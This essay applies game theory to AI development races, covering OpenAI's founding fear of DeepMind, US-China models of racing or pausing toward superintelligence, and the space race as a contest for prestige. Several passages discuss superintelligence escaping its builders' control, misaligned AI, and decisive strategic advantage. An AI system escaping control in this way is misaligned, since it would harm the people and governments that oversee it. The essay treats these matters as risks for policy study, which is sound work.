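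In 2015, however, the founders had little doubt about Google's move. DeepMind was already at work, so *q* was close to 100%, and pressing on was worth 2, compared with 0.5 for holding back. Schaefer and Sohn would call this prudence rather than diffidence, a term they reserve for people who don't know what kind of opponent they face. But the founders couldn't know how Google would behave if it won.

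The table also assumes that two laboratories racing is better than leaving the race to Google. A correspondent whose name is redacted in the court papers disputed a similar assumption in January 2016, warning Musk that OpenAI's plan to publish its work could increase the risk to the world. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that sharing everything helped with recruitment in the meantime. If a second laboratory raised the danger enough, the value of both pressing on would fall below 0.5. Holding back would then be the better choice whatever Google did, so fear of Google would not be a reason to found a rival.

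### Doubt about the other side's doubt

Even a party that thinks its rival is probably peaceful has to ask whether the rival thinks the same of it. Suppose, with the amounts above, that I see a 10% chance that my rival is an aggressor. That alone is no reason to press on. But a peaceful rival may suspect me and press on out of fear. If one in six peaceful rivals would do so, the total chance that mine presses on is 10% plus a sixth of the other 90%, which is 25%. If the chance is any higher, I should press on too, even though my rival may also be peaceful.

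Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, an armed householder comes downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot in self-defence. Schelling asked whether a temptation too small to cause an attack by itself could grow through such reasoning until both sides attacked.

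His argument depends on an advantage for whoever strikes first, since otherwise both sides could safely wait. It also depends on some real doubt to begin with, such as a chance that the other side will attack irrationally. When he worked through the case of two rational parties, they held back while that chance was below a threshold and attacked once it was above, with no gradual build-up of fear. The comparison with AI laboratories is loose, because a laboratory that starts early doesn't disable its rivals. It fits only if the first to reach AGI could stop the rest, as Musk's remark about one mind ruling the world implies.

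*Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), by the economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, shows how little it can take to start an arms race. In its model, two countries decide at the same time whether to buy new weapons, and each knows its own cost of arming but not the other's. Nearly every country would prefer that neither armed, but would arm if it expected the other to. For a few, arming costs so little that they do it regardless.

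In an example with invented numbers, countries' costs of arming are spread evenly between 0 and 10. A country that arms against an unarmed rival gains 0.5 before its costs, and one that stays unarmed against an armed rival loses 12. The 5% of countries with costs below 0.5 arm whatever they expect their rival to do. The others therefore face a 5% chance of losing 12 if they stay unarmed, which makes arming worthwhile at costs up to about 1.1. That raises the share that arms to 11%, which gives still more countries a reason to arm. The share then rises to 17%, 25%, 34% and eventually 100%.

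This result requires enough countries at every level of reluctance. If the other 95% all had costs near 8, the first 5% would arm and nobody would follow them. It also requires that the countries not communicate. Baliga and Sjöström found that if the countries that arm regardless are rare enough, messages that cost nothing and bind nobody can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero. Brockman hoped in 2015 that OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and collaborate widely, but in the published emails nobody suggests talking to DeepMind about going slower.

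Restraint collapses in much the same way in Schaefer and Sohn's money game, where people doubt how much others mind unequal holdings. If *w* is the weight a person gives to avoiding inequality, the condition for holding back works out as

chance that the other holds back ≥ 1/2 + 1/(6*w*)

A person with a weight of 1 needs a 67% chance, and one with a weight of one third needs certainty. For some people to hold back while others don't, there must be someone on the borderline who needs exactly the chance the population offers. Without such a person, there may be no stable level of restraint.

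If weights are spread evenly between one third and 1, everyone can hold back, because even the least willing person, who needs to be certain that all the others will hold back, has that certainty. If the bottom of the range falls to 0.32, 2% of people are below one third and always press on. Those just above one third can then no longer be certain, so they press on too. This raises the share to 4%, and the next rounds raise it to 6%, 9%, 13%, 18%, 30%, 78% and finally everybody.

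This collapse requires people to reason perfectly, to know how weights are distributed, and to choose only once, all at the same time. Schaefer and Sohn describe a simulation by Peter Vanderschraaf whose players learn from experience instead of reasoning perfectly. In it, even a tiny share of dominators eventually leads the moderates to attack, but a population without any dominators stays peaceful.

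These models describe the founders' relations with one another better than their relations with Google, because Google's choice was public. In "Honest Thoughts", Brockman and Sutskever told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement "because we don't understand your cost function", a term for the quantity a system is designed to minimise. They didn't know what he wanted, so they couldn't predict what he would do with control. They also admitted that they had kept quiet about their concerns because they feared losing both partners, so Musk and Altman knew less about them.

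### Anthropic and xAI

OpenAI soon became a reason for others to start laboratories. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021, saying they wanted a company that put safety at the centre of its work. Anthropic later argued that if it paused alone, careless developers would set the pace. Altman had written something similar about Google in 2015.

Musk's reasons for founding xAI in 2023 were more varied. He said he wanted an AI that sought the truth and tried to understand the universe, and he presented it as an alternative to Google and to an OpenAI that he thought Microsoft controlled. His defensive motive was older. According to OpenAI, when he left the organization in 2018 he said that Google and DeepMind needed a relevant competitor and that he would build it himself.

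More entrants make restraint harder, even if each is as trustworthy as the last. Suppose a developer thinks each rival has an independent 10% chance of pressing on, and that one rival doing so is enough to ruin it. With one rival, the risk is below the 25% threshold, so the developer should hold back. With three, the chance that at least one presses on is 27%, so it should no longer hold back. Each founder could therefore sincerely believe that one more careful laboratory would make the world safer, yet by starting one give the existing laboratories less reason to wait.

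Brockman's journal is direct evidence that OpenAI feared a new competitor. In November 2017 he wrote that he was really unsure things would end well if Musk started one. OpenAI says this worry was one reason Brockman and Sutskever refused to commit to the nonprofit on Musk's terms, because they might have been stuck without money while Musk built AGI at Tesla.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI frightened DeepMind. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* notes that DeepMind didn't seem to welcome the competition, and Altman described DeepMind's counteroffers as going to war. But an employer that only wanted to keep good researchers would make counteroffers too. The emails come from OpenAI's side, so they can't show what Hassabis feared.

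### Control, credit and money

A reader's comment beneath *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman* makes a good case against taking the founders' fear at face value. The commenter suggests that people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing there is and believe they can do it better than anyone else, and that Musk would have found another complaint about Google if he hadn't had the one he did. This would explain why the founders showed so little interest in joining an existing project and improving it.

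Fear of Google explains why Musk wanted a strong rival to it, but not why he sought control of that rival in 2017. Brockman and Sutskever recalled him saying that he hated being chief executive but needed the post so that everyone would know he was in charge. OpenAI says he wanted majority ownership partly to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, and that he surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. These claims come from his opponents in a lawsuit. His request for 50–60% of the shares is better supported, because a message from the time records it.

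Musk's departure from OpenAI is harder to interpret. If he had cared only about stopping Google, he might have kept funding OpenAI as the best available counterweight, whoever ran it. But he had also concluded that OpenAI would fail. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, told him in January 2018 that OpenAI couldn't raise enough money to compete seriously and that attaching it to Tesla was the most promising option. Musk then wrote that even Tesla had only a small but nonzero chance of being a counterweight to Google. Fear of Google could therefore have led him to Tesla, which he already controlled.

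The others had mixed motives as well. Brockman and Sutskever offered to give up shares and personal control and to make themselves easy to fire, which is the strongest evidence of sincere fear in the correspondence. In the same email they admitted that the prospect of financial returns in two or three years had been driving their decisions and had kept them from pressing Musk about control. They also couldn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman, because his stated reasons kept changing. When Musk doubted in November that they could raise the money themselves, Brockman expressed a motive Hobbes would have recognised as glory, writing that succeeding would show Musk "that we can outperform him even at something he's great at".

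Fear still best explains why OpenAI was founded when it was, and against whom. A group after money would hardly have started with a nonprofit, and Altman wrote in 2022 that he had never held shares in it. The wish for control explains the 2017 break better than fear does. Money mattered more as the cost of keeping up with Google rose, partly because acting on that fear took money. In December 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year immediately or should forget it.

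Three months later OpenAI created a company whose first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. Any returns above that would go to the nonprofit. In a draft of the announcement, Altman said OpenAI was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even at the investors' expense, to avoid a race that made safety hard to prioritise. The offer covered only rivals that OpenAI already trusted, so it did not address the fear of Google.

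## The United States and China: the fear of coming second

By 2024 many Americans in AI feared China much as OpenAI's founders had feared a company. They worried that China would be first to build AGI, or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities), and would use it to dominate everyone else. That year the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, as Katzke and Futerman (2024) report in *The Manhattan Trap*.

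A government that races only because it fears second place should be in an assurance game, where it would stop if it were sure its rival had. Yet people who want the United States to race usually describe a prisoner's dilemma. In one recent model, even a catastrophe that would ruin both countries gives neither a reason to wait. Much of this disagreement is about what each country should expect the other to do.

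### Why second place might be intolerable

In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort expert opinion into three groups. Supporters of the "dominance doctrine" expect AI systems to take over AI research, after which even a small lead would keep growing. They think the leading country could then develop weapons that disarm its rivals, including those with nuclear arsenals, with little loss to itself. Strategists call this a decisive strategic advantage. Supporters also assume that the country could keep its own AI under control.

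Supporters of the "extinction doctrine" reject that last assumption, so for them it hardly matters who finishes first. The "replacement doctrine" is that AI will do much of the work people do now without overturning the balance of power. Coming second would then mean lost sales and slower growth, which is a reason for competition in Hobbes's sense but hardly a reason to fear for one's survival. A fear strong enough to justify racing towards superintelligence therefore depends on believing something like the dominance doctrine.

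Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give several reasons to doubt that leading in AI would bring a decisive advantage. That advantage may depend on the size of the lead. If AI improves in steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one just behind it. Long leads may also be hard to keep, because a well-equipped state could probably steal the leading model. On a five-level scale of security against such theft, AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three. And if AI development suddenly accelerated, the leading country might lose control of its systems before it could use them against anyone.

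Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that none of this is conclusive, but a government can be afraid even if it is mistaken. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, but they think the prospect of one could worry foreign governments enough to make them consider war.

### Two ways of acting first

Hobbes used "anticipation" to mean mastering other people before they could master you. In AI, a country can try to preempt its rival by reaching superintelligence first or by stopping the rival's project before it succeeds.

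The first leaves the rival free to keep working until somebody finishes. The second is an attack, and governments have considered such attacks before. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall in *Superintelligence Strategy* that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The United States also seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

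The two forms suit different motives. A country that wants the prize has to finish its own project, since wrecking a rival's wouldn't produce it, but a country that is only afraid could settle for a stalemate in which nobody finishes.

### How a shared catastrophe drops out

The bleakest model of the first form is in Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026). Two countries are developing AGI, and the game ends when one of them, the leader, deploys it. If the AGI is safe, the leader takes most or all of its value. If it isn't, both countries suffer the same catastrophe. Waiting allows more safety research, which makes the AGI more likely to be safe when it is deployed.

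Let V be the value of safe AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the cost of a catastrophe to each country, I the leader's investment, and S the share of the value that goes to the follower. The average payoffs are

leader = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = SπV − (1 − π)D

A country prefers leading to following when the first amount is larger. The term (1 − π)D is in both, so it cancels, and the condition becomes

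V > I ÷ ((1 − 2S)π)

The size of the loss from a catastrophe no longer affects whether a country should deploy AGI. Suppose that AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, the leader invests 1 and the follower gets nothing. The country should deploy if AGI is worth more than 1.25, whether it would lose 10 or 10 million in a catastrophe.

Without a rival, it would deploy only if its own average payoff were positive:

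V > (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ ((1 − S)π)

If a catastrophe means a loss of 100, a country expects to gain by deploying AGI only if AGI is worth more than 26.25. Tan calls the range between 1.25 and 26.25 the "suicide region", where a country expects to lose by deploying but deploys anyway because it expects to lose even more if it lets the other deploy. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000, the upper limit of the region rises to 251.25 and the lower limit stays at 1.25. Someone who counted both countries' losses would be more cautious than either country, and if the loss were 100, would wait until AGI was worth 51.25.

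The algebra is right, but the follower's payoff applies only when the rival has deployed, so neither formula covers the case where both countries wait. Tan acknowledges this, but assumes by default that the rival will accelerate because the race is already under way. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND, in which the countries choose before the race begins. In their model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) exceeds the advantage of moving first.

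Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence shows how much this matters. In a nuclear standoff, a country that waits keeps the peace, to which he assigns a value of zero. The threshold for attacking is (I + (1 − π)D) ÷ π, which rises with the cost of war. With the numbers above, it would be 26.25, the same as for a country with no rival. The same formula would apply to AI if one country's waiting meant that nobody deployed.

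### The same catastrophe with a choice on both sides

Suppose now that each country can hold back or race. The prize is worth 10, and if both race, each has an even chance of getting it. If both hold back, each gets 4. If either or both race, there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe that harms both, in which case neither gets the prize. If a catastrophe is worth −100 to each country, a country that races alone gets 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 on average. The other payoffs can be calculated the same way.

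| Average payoff to a country | Catastrophe costs 100 | Catastrophe costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 4 |
| It races alone | −12 | 6 |
| Both race | −16 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | −20 | −2 |

The first column of payoffs is an assurance game and the second is a prisoner's dilemma. In both, a country whose rival races gains 4 by racing too, which is Tan's cancellation. But if the rival holds back, racing leaves the country 16 worse off in the assurance game and 2 better off in the prisoner's dilemma. The game changes from one to the other when the loss from a catastrophe is 20, twice the value of the prize.

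If the harm from a catastrophe is set at 100, a country should race only if it thinks there is more than an 80% chance that its rival will. If the harm is 1,000, it would need to be more than 98% sure. A worse catastrophe therefore makes restraint easier to maintain, the opposite of Tan's conclusion. His conclusion holds only when a country is practically certain that its rival is racing.

Tan expects little change from "warning shots", limited AI disasters that might frighten governments into cooperating, because they only raise the estimate of D. But if a warning shot raised that estimate from 10 to 100, it would move both countries from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game. They might still race, but each would have a reason to stop if it could trust the other to stop too.

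A country may do better to hold back even when it is certain that its rival will race. The table assumes that the danger is 20% whether one country races or both do, but a second racer could raise it to 40%, for instance because both hurried more. If a catastrophe is worth −100, racing too would then be worth −37, while holding back would still be worth −20. Tan's model leaves out this added danger because only one country deploys in it.

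### Fear and gain inside the model

Tan writes that the loser would forfeit its sovereignty, but his formulas don't include a penalty for that, so the loser only misses the prize. The model is therefore closer to competition for gain than to diffidence, and separating the two motives changes the result.

Suppose a government gains nothing from winning but loses 10 if its rival wins safely. Mutual restraint is still worth 4 and a catastrophe costs only 10, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Racing alone is now worth −2, racing when the rival also races −6, and holding back alone −10. This is an assurance game, because a government that gains nothing from winning has no reason to race if its rival holds back. In this example, the wish for the prize creates the prisoner's dilemma.

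Fear still makes restraint more fragile. When the prize is worth 10 and a catastrophe is worth −100, a country should race if it thinks its rival is more than 80% likely to race. Adding the same penalty of 10 for being dominated lowers that threshold to 67%.

Tan also considers a country that thinks it is more careful than its rival. The risk of catastrophe then doesn't cancel out of the comparison, because it depends on who deploys. If a government thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, and it puts the harm from a catastrophe at 100, it has an extra reason worth 10 to deploy first, as much as the whole prize. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with the harm a catastrophe would do, so the governments most worried about AI could race hardest. Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally has the same form. But the premium, too, applies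 only if the rival would otherwise deploy, so the careful government could wait if its rival would.

One of Tan's remedies is to guarantee the follower a share of the winnings. With the numbers used above, a share of about 49% would make each country as cautious as someone who counted both countries' losses. This would work well against greed but would do less for a government afraid of being dominated, since a cheque from the winner wouldn't restore its independence. His other remedy is a deposit that a country forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. To have its full effect, the deposit would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe. He concedes that nobody could post that much, though a smaller deposit would help.

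### When two countries might pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model the rivalry as a game between two states. Each chooses either to race to superintelligence or to pause to make it safe. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of what it builds. One that pauses has no such risk but is slower. If two equally capable states choose differently and there is little doubt about how to build superintelligence, the one that races wins about 82% of the time.

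One game-theory model of the AI race compares the harm from losing control with the value of a safe victory, which is set at 1. Depending on that harm and on how far one state is ahead, the two states are in one of four "strategic worlds". In Preemption, both race and neither would gain by stopping alone. In Trust, an assurance game, there are two stable outcomes, one in which both states race and one in which both pause. In Safe Harmony, both pause. In Subversion, the leading state pauses while the one behind races.

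For two equally capable states, the formulas in the paper's appendix put the boundaries here:

| Conditions | Preemption if the cost is | Trust if the cost is | Safe Harmony if the cost is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little technical uncertainty | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more technical uncertainty | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | above 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, little technical uncertainty | below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | above 5.9 |

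Losing control thus doesn't have to be even twice as bad as winning is good for a pause to become possible, and that threshold is easily met if the alternative to winning is extinction. Above the higher boundary, a state should pause even if its rival is racing. This can't happen in Tan's model, because a country that waits has no influence on the danger. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses against an equal rival still wins about 18% of the time, and when it does there is no catastrophe.

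Subversion, in which the leading state pauses and the trailing state races, requires one state to be ahead. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, and there is little technical uncertainty, Subversion occurs at costs from about 1.4 to 3.6. The leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the trailing state races because it sees this as its only chance to win. Above a cost of 3.6, the trailing state prefers to pause too. This is awkward for a leading country such as the United States, because the lead that lets it slow down may also tempt its rival to try to catch up.

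In this model, states that pause still pursue superintelligence, but safely, and one of them still wins, so the model has little bearing on a permanent ban. The 15% is also a judgement. Roussel and colleagues support it with surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on the scale of extinction, but we can't infer from those surveys what number a government would use.

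The paper argues that governments increasingly worry about losing control. It cites the 2023 letter in which over 30,000 people asked for a six-month pause, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit that year, and the AI safety institutes that followed. Two of the paper's contributors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter and in 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The evidence shows that officials took the danger seriously enough to hold summits and open institutes, but not that any of them would give up a lead because of it.

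### The case for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion by starting from a premise of the argument for racing, that superintelligence would give its owner power over every other military. People who believe this should also expect rivals to risk war to stop it from being built, and expect disaster if it escaped control. They should worry that the few people in charge of it could take over their own country, so an American victory might end American democracy. If all this is true, each country would prefer that neither built it.

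Katzke and Futerman call the result a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, both racing 1 and holding back alone 0. Restraint is then the better choice if there is an 11% chance that the other side will hold back, so inspections could be far from perfect. The threshold is this low because the example makes coming second barely worse than a race. If holding back alone left a state at its rival's mercy and were worth −100, the state would need to be about 93% sure of the other side's restraint. They could reply that a race might also end in war or extinction, but then mutual racing would need a much lower value as well.

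Another of their examples shows how easily the wish to survive can become a reason to race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. Suppose it also regards Chinese domination as just as bad as extinction. It would then build, because 10% is less than 20%, so a rather small suspicion of China is enough. But an agreement that reduced the 20% to 5% would reverse the decision, even if the United States cared no more about humanity than before.

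Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could manage this for superintelligence, though probably not for AI in general. Inspections tend to fail when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, or when monitoring it exposes other secrets. A superintelligence project would need data centres of a size that few other activities require, and no country's economy would yet depend on it. They concede that inspection would be harder if developers learned to train such systems across many smaller sites or with much less computing power.

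Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adjust a prisoner's dilemma that they attribute to supporters of racing. In the original version, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because a hurried project could end in disaster in many ways. They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because even the winner might not gain a decisive advantage.

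They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only of strict dominance. Against a restrained rival, racing and holding back are now both worth 3, but against a racing rival, racing is still worth 1 and holding back nothing. A government with these payoffs would never do worse by racing than by holding back. Their case would be stronger if extinction were far worse than a rival's domination, a possibility they set aside.

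Their argument depends on the claim that one country's choice affects the other's. If the United States races, it signals to China that restraint won't last, and China becomes more likely to race. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, because they think no government is that committed. Tan, by contrast, treats a rival that is certain to race as the normal case.

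### Striking at the rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to use the second form of preemption, sabotaging any rival project that seems close to giving its owner control over everyone else. States would start with covert interference and, in the extreme case, attack data centres. If every state knows this, none should try to gain such control. They call this deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, and they believe it already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

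A credible threat of sabotage can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above, where a catastrophe subtracts 10 from a country's payoff, a country that holds back stops a racing rival half the time. A stopped project brings no gain and poses no danger. Racing alone is then worth 3 instead of 6, which is less than the 4 from mutual restraint. Holding back alone is worth −1 instead of −2, which is still less than the 2 from both racing. Any chance of stopping the rival above one third would also produce an assurance game.

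The example leaves out retaliation, which is the main difficulty. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. The two countries' leaders may also regard superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to act. But governments have risked nuclear war before, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think a strike would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself rapidly. Tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could make a crisis worse.

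Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the threat works only if the other side already believes in it. They also expect the threat to delay AI rather than stop it, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let smaller data centres do the same work. Researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and a 2025 work by Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

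The United States could try to reassure its rivals instead of threatening them. Patell and Guest ask how it could convince them that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. A public promise would put its reputation at stake, but reputation may matter little to a country about to gain control over all the others. Its leaders could also change, or change their minds once they had that much power. If rivals doubt that total dominance is possible or that the United States wants it, a modest promise may be enough to keep them from attacking. Musk had a similar problem reassuring Brockman and Sutskever in 2017.

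### What Washington and its companies say

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a model that came close to the best American ones. Amodei responded with an essay on DeepSeek and US limits on chip exports. He wrote that AI companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail" (quoted by Amadori and colleagues). He also thought a temporary lead could become a durable one. His argument sums up the dominance doctrine and clearly expresses the fear of coming second. It also suits Anthropic commercially, since controls that slow Chinese developers hold back its competitors.

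Other companies have cited competition with China in arguments about ordinary business. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI opposed some AI regulation, including rules on copyrighted material, arguing that it would harm American chances in the race. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in August 2026 on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Such remarks may be sincere, but a company that cared only about profit would make them too.

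The government's statements are better evidence of national policy. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the White House's July 2025 action plan had "Winning the Race" in its title and called it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". The administration also promised to remove "unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. In September 2026, when Amodei and others were asking for slower AI development, Donald Trump replied that the only check AI needed was a smart president. Rendall and colleagues quote him as writing "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and adding that the United States was leading China and would continue to.

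None of these official statements offers to stop if China stops. A government moved only by fear would have good reason to make that offer, particularly while it was ahead and would risk less by waiting. Trump's slogan describes a prize for the winner, so it fits the wish for gain at least as well as the fear of losing, and it has a touch of national pride. But politicians simplify for voters, and a government privately willing to make a deal might still talk like this to get better terms.

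The belief that AI could escape control also seems to have little weight in these statements, which undermines the argument from fear. A superintelligence powerful enough to put every other country at its owner's mercy would also be extremely dangerous to the country that built it. A government that dismisses this danger as fantasy has less reason to believe that superintelligence would give its owner such power. The countries would still be competing for economic and military advantage, and that contest could still be fierce. Katzke and Futerman wrote in late 2024 that most American politicians wanted a general technological lead over China, and that this didn't require a race to superintelligence.

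### Whether China is racing

In 2017 China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Musk circulated it among OpenAI's founders. A country can aim to lead in AI because it wants better factories, hospitals and weapons, without trying to build AGI before anyone else.

The clearest Chinese statement about superintelligence comes from a company, Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced in 2025 a plan to reach it with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used this to argue that an American moratorium would hand China a huge advantage. But $53 billion is less than a tenth of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend in 2026 alone. Like them, Alibaba has customers to win, so its plan is weak evidence of what the Chinese government wants.

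Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the story of a race between the United States and China goes well beyond the facts. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote his finding that neither China's public rhetoric nor the available evidence on its investment and use of resources shows it racing toward AGI. He warns that the story creates mistrust and makes cooperation harder. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still think that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

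This is the better-supported view, though it rests partly on an absence of evidence, and a government could hide a project, at least while it was small. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also supported their claim that no AGI race had begun by noting that governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers published their models for anyone to download. The low government investment has become less reassuring, at least on the American side, because companies now spend so much that a government could race without paying for it.

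If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, Tan's starting assumption is wrong about China today. Suppose the true chance that China will race is 30% and a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100, as in the earlier table. Holding back is then worth −3.2 to the United States on average, and racing is worth −13.2. A government that assumed China was certain to race would race too, and do 10 worse on average. It might never discover its mistake, because China could respond by racing, which would seem to confirm the assumption.

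China also has reason to be afraid, whatever the American government intends. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military analysts' reactions to AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The analysts repeatedly treated DeepMind's abilities as part of American state power. If Chinese officials still think this way, American companies competing only for customers can look to them like a national project. Even complete restraint by Washington might then not reassure Beijing, unless Washington could also show that it had some control over what American companies were building.

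## The race to the Moon: a contest for standing

Pride may play some part in the American wish to beat China, but AI could bring so much wealth and military power that it is hard to tell how large a part. The motive is easier to see in the space race of the 1960s, because a Moon landing was expected to bring little wealth or power, and the memos and tapes of the officials who decided to pay for one are now public.

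The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. On April 12, 1961, it made Yuri Gagarin the first person in orbit. President John F. Kennedy congratulated the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, by telegram the same day, according to JFK Library (2018). On May 25 Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the decade ended. He had not been passionate about the idea before. NASA's *A Historic Meeting on Spaceflight* notes that before Gagarin's flight he had declined to give much more money to Project Apollo, then a plan to fly around the Moon.

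### How Kennedy chose the Moon

Kennedy at first thought estimates of more than $20 billion for a landing seemed too high, and he put off a decision, according to *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*. On April 20, in *Memorandum for Vice President*, Kennedy (1961) asked Lyndon Johnson whether the country could beat the Soviets with a laboratory in space, a trip around the Moon or a landing there, or whether any other space programme "promises dramatic results in which we could win". He also asked about the cost and whether people were working 24 hours a day. He didn't ask what the projects might discover or whether they would make the country safer.

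Johnson (1961), in *Evaluation of Space Program*, replied that the Soviets were ahead in "world prestige" but that the United States might land people on the Moon first, by 1966 or 1967. Wernher von Braun, the NASA engineer who had designed Germany's V-2 missile, wrote to Johnson the next day with the odds of beating the Soviets at each project. He saw no good chance with a manned laboratory, a "sporting chance" of sending a crew around the Moon first, and an "excellent chance" of landing one first. A landing appealed partly because it was too difficult for either side to achieve soon. It needed a rocket about ten times as powerful as anything the Soviets had, so their head start would matter less.

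On May 8, NASA's head, James Webb, and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, sent Johnson the report that became the basis for Apollo. They thought a country might undertake a space project for science, for commercial or civilian use, for military use or for prestige. They judged that the United States was behind only in prestige, though the Soviet lead in large rockets might one day matter militarily. They recommended pursuing projects for prestige even if their other value was "marginal or economically unjustified". They also wanted to send people, because machines alone would not capture "the imagination of the world".

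Kennedy was blunter in private. On November 21, 1962, he met Webb and others to discuss whether another $440 million could bring the landing forward from October 1967 to May 1967. Webb doubted that the money would save much time. According to Day's *Transcript of Presidential Meeting in the Cabinet Room of the White House*, Webb wanted a broad programme that would make the country preeminent in space, but Kennedy answered that everything should serve "getting onto the Moon ahead of the Russians". He said he was "not that interested in space", and that only the hope of beating the Soviets from behind could justify such "fantastic expenditures". He also said it would be "very serious" if the United States came second by six months because he hadn't given the project enough priority.

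### The three tests applied to Apollo

The clearest sign that Kennedy wanted standing is that a secret landing would have been useless to him. In the same meeting, he brought up a scientific instrument at Stanford University that was costing $125 million and that everyone told him was the best in the world. Others had to remind him that it was a linear accelerator, a machine for studying particles. "I'm sorry, that's wonderful, but nobody knows anything about it!" he said.

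The officials accepted disadvantages so that the American effort would be seen, and NASA made its attempts in public despite warnings. Webb and McNamara warned that the Americans would be playing with their cards face up while the Soviets kept theirs face down. Frank Stanton, the head of the broadcaster CBS, told Johnson's advisers that publicising failures would weaken public support.

The test of shared gains removes the motive of competition, and the Moon offered almost nothing to divide. Kennedy told the United Nations on September 20, 1963, that space "offers no problems of sovereignty" and asked why the first flight to the Moon should be "a matter of national competition", as the JFK Library quotes him. Neither country could expect to gain land or income at the other's expense. Yet the United States was spending billions of dollars a year to get there first, so the wish for gain cannot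 explain much of its effort.

In the same speech Kennedy proposed "a joint expedition to the moon", as quoted in The Space Review's *Murdering Apollo*. This went further than sharing gains, because the two countries would also have shared the credit. He had raised the idea with Khrushchev in Vienna in June 1961, ten days after announcing the lunar goal, and Khrushchev had shown no interest. In 1963, *Russ praise president's U.N. speech* (Smith, 1963) reported that the Soviet delegates at the United Nations "seemed delighted". NASA describes Khrushchev as unenthusiastic, but The Space Review's *Analyzing the new Kennedy tape* (2011) reports that he gave an ambiguous but positive reply on November 1, and that Kennedy told Webb on November 12 to prepare specific proposals. Kennedy was killed ten days later, and the idea was soon abandoned.

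A leader who cared only about coming first would be unlikely to offer to go to the Moon together with the Soviet Union, unless he expected to lose. Kennedy had also told the Soviet ambassador in August that scientific prestige was "not very important". He may have been bargaining, but the offer suggests that there was a limit to what he would give up for standing.

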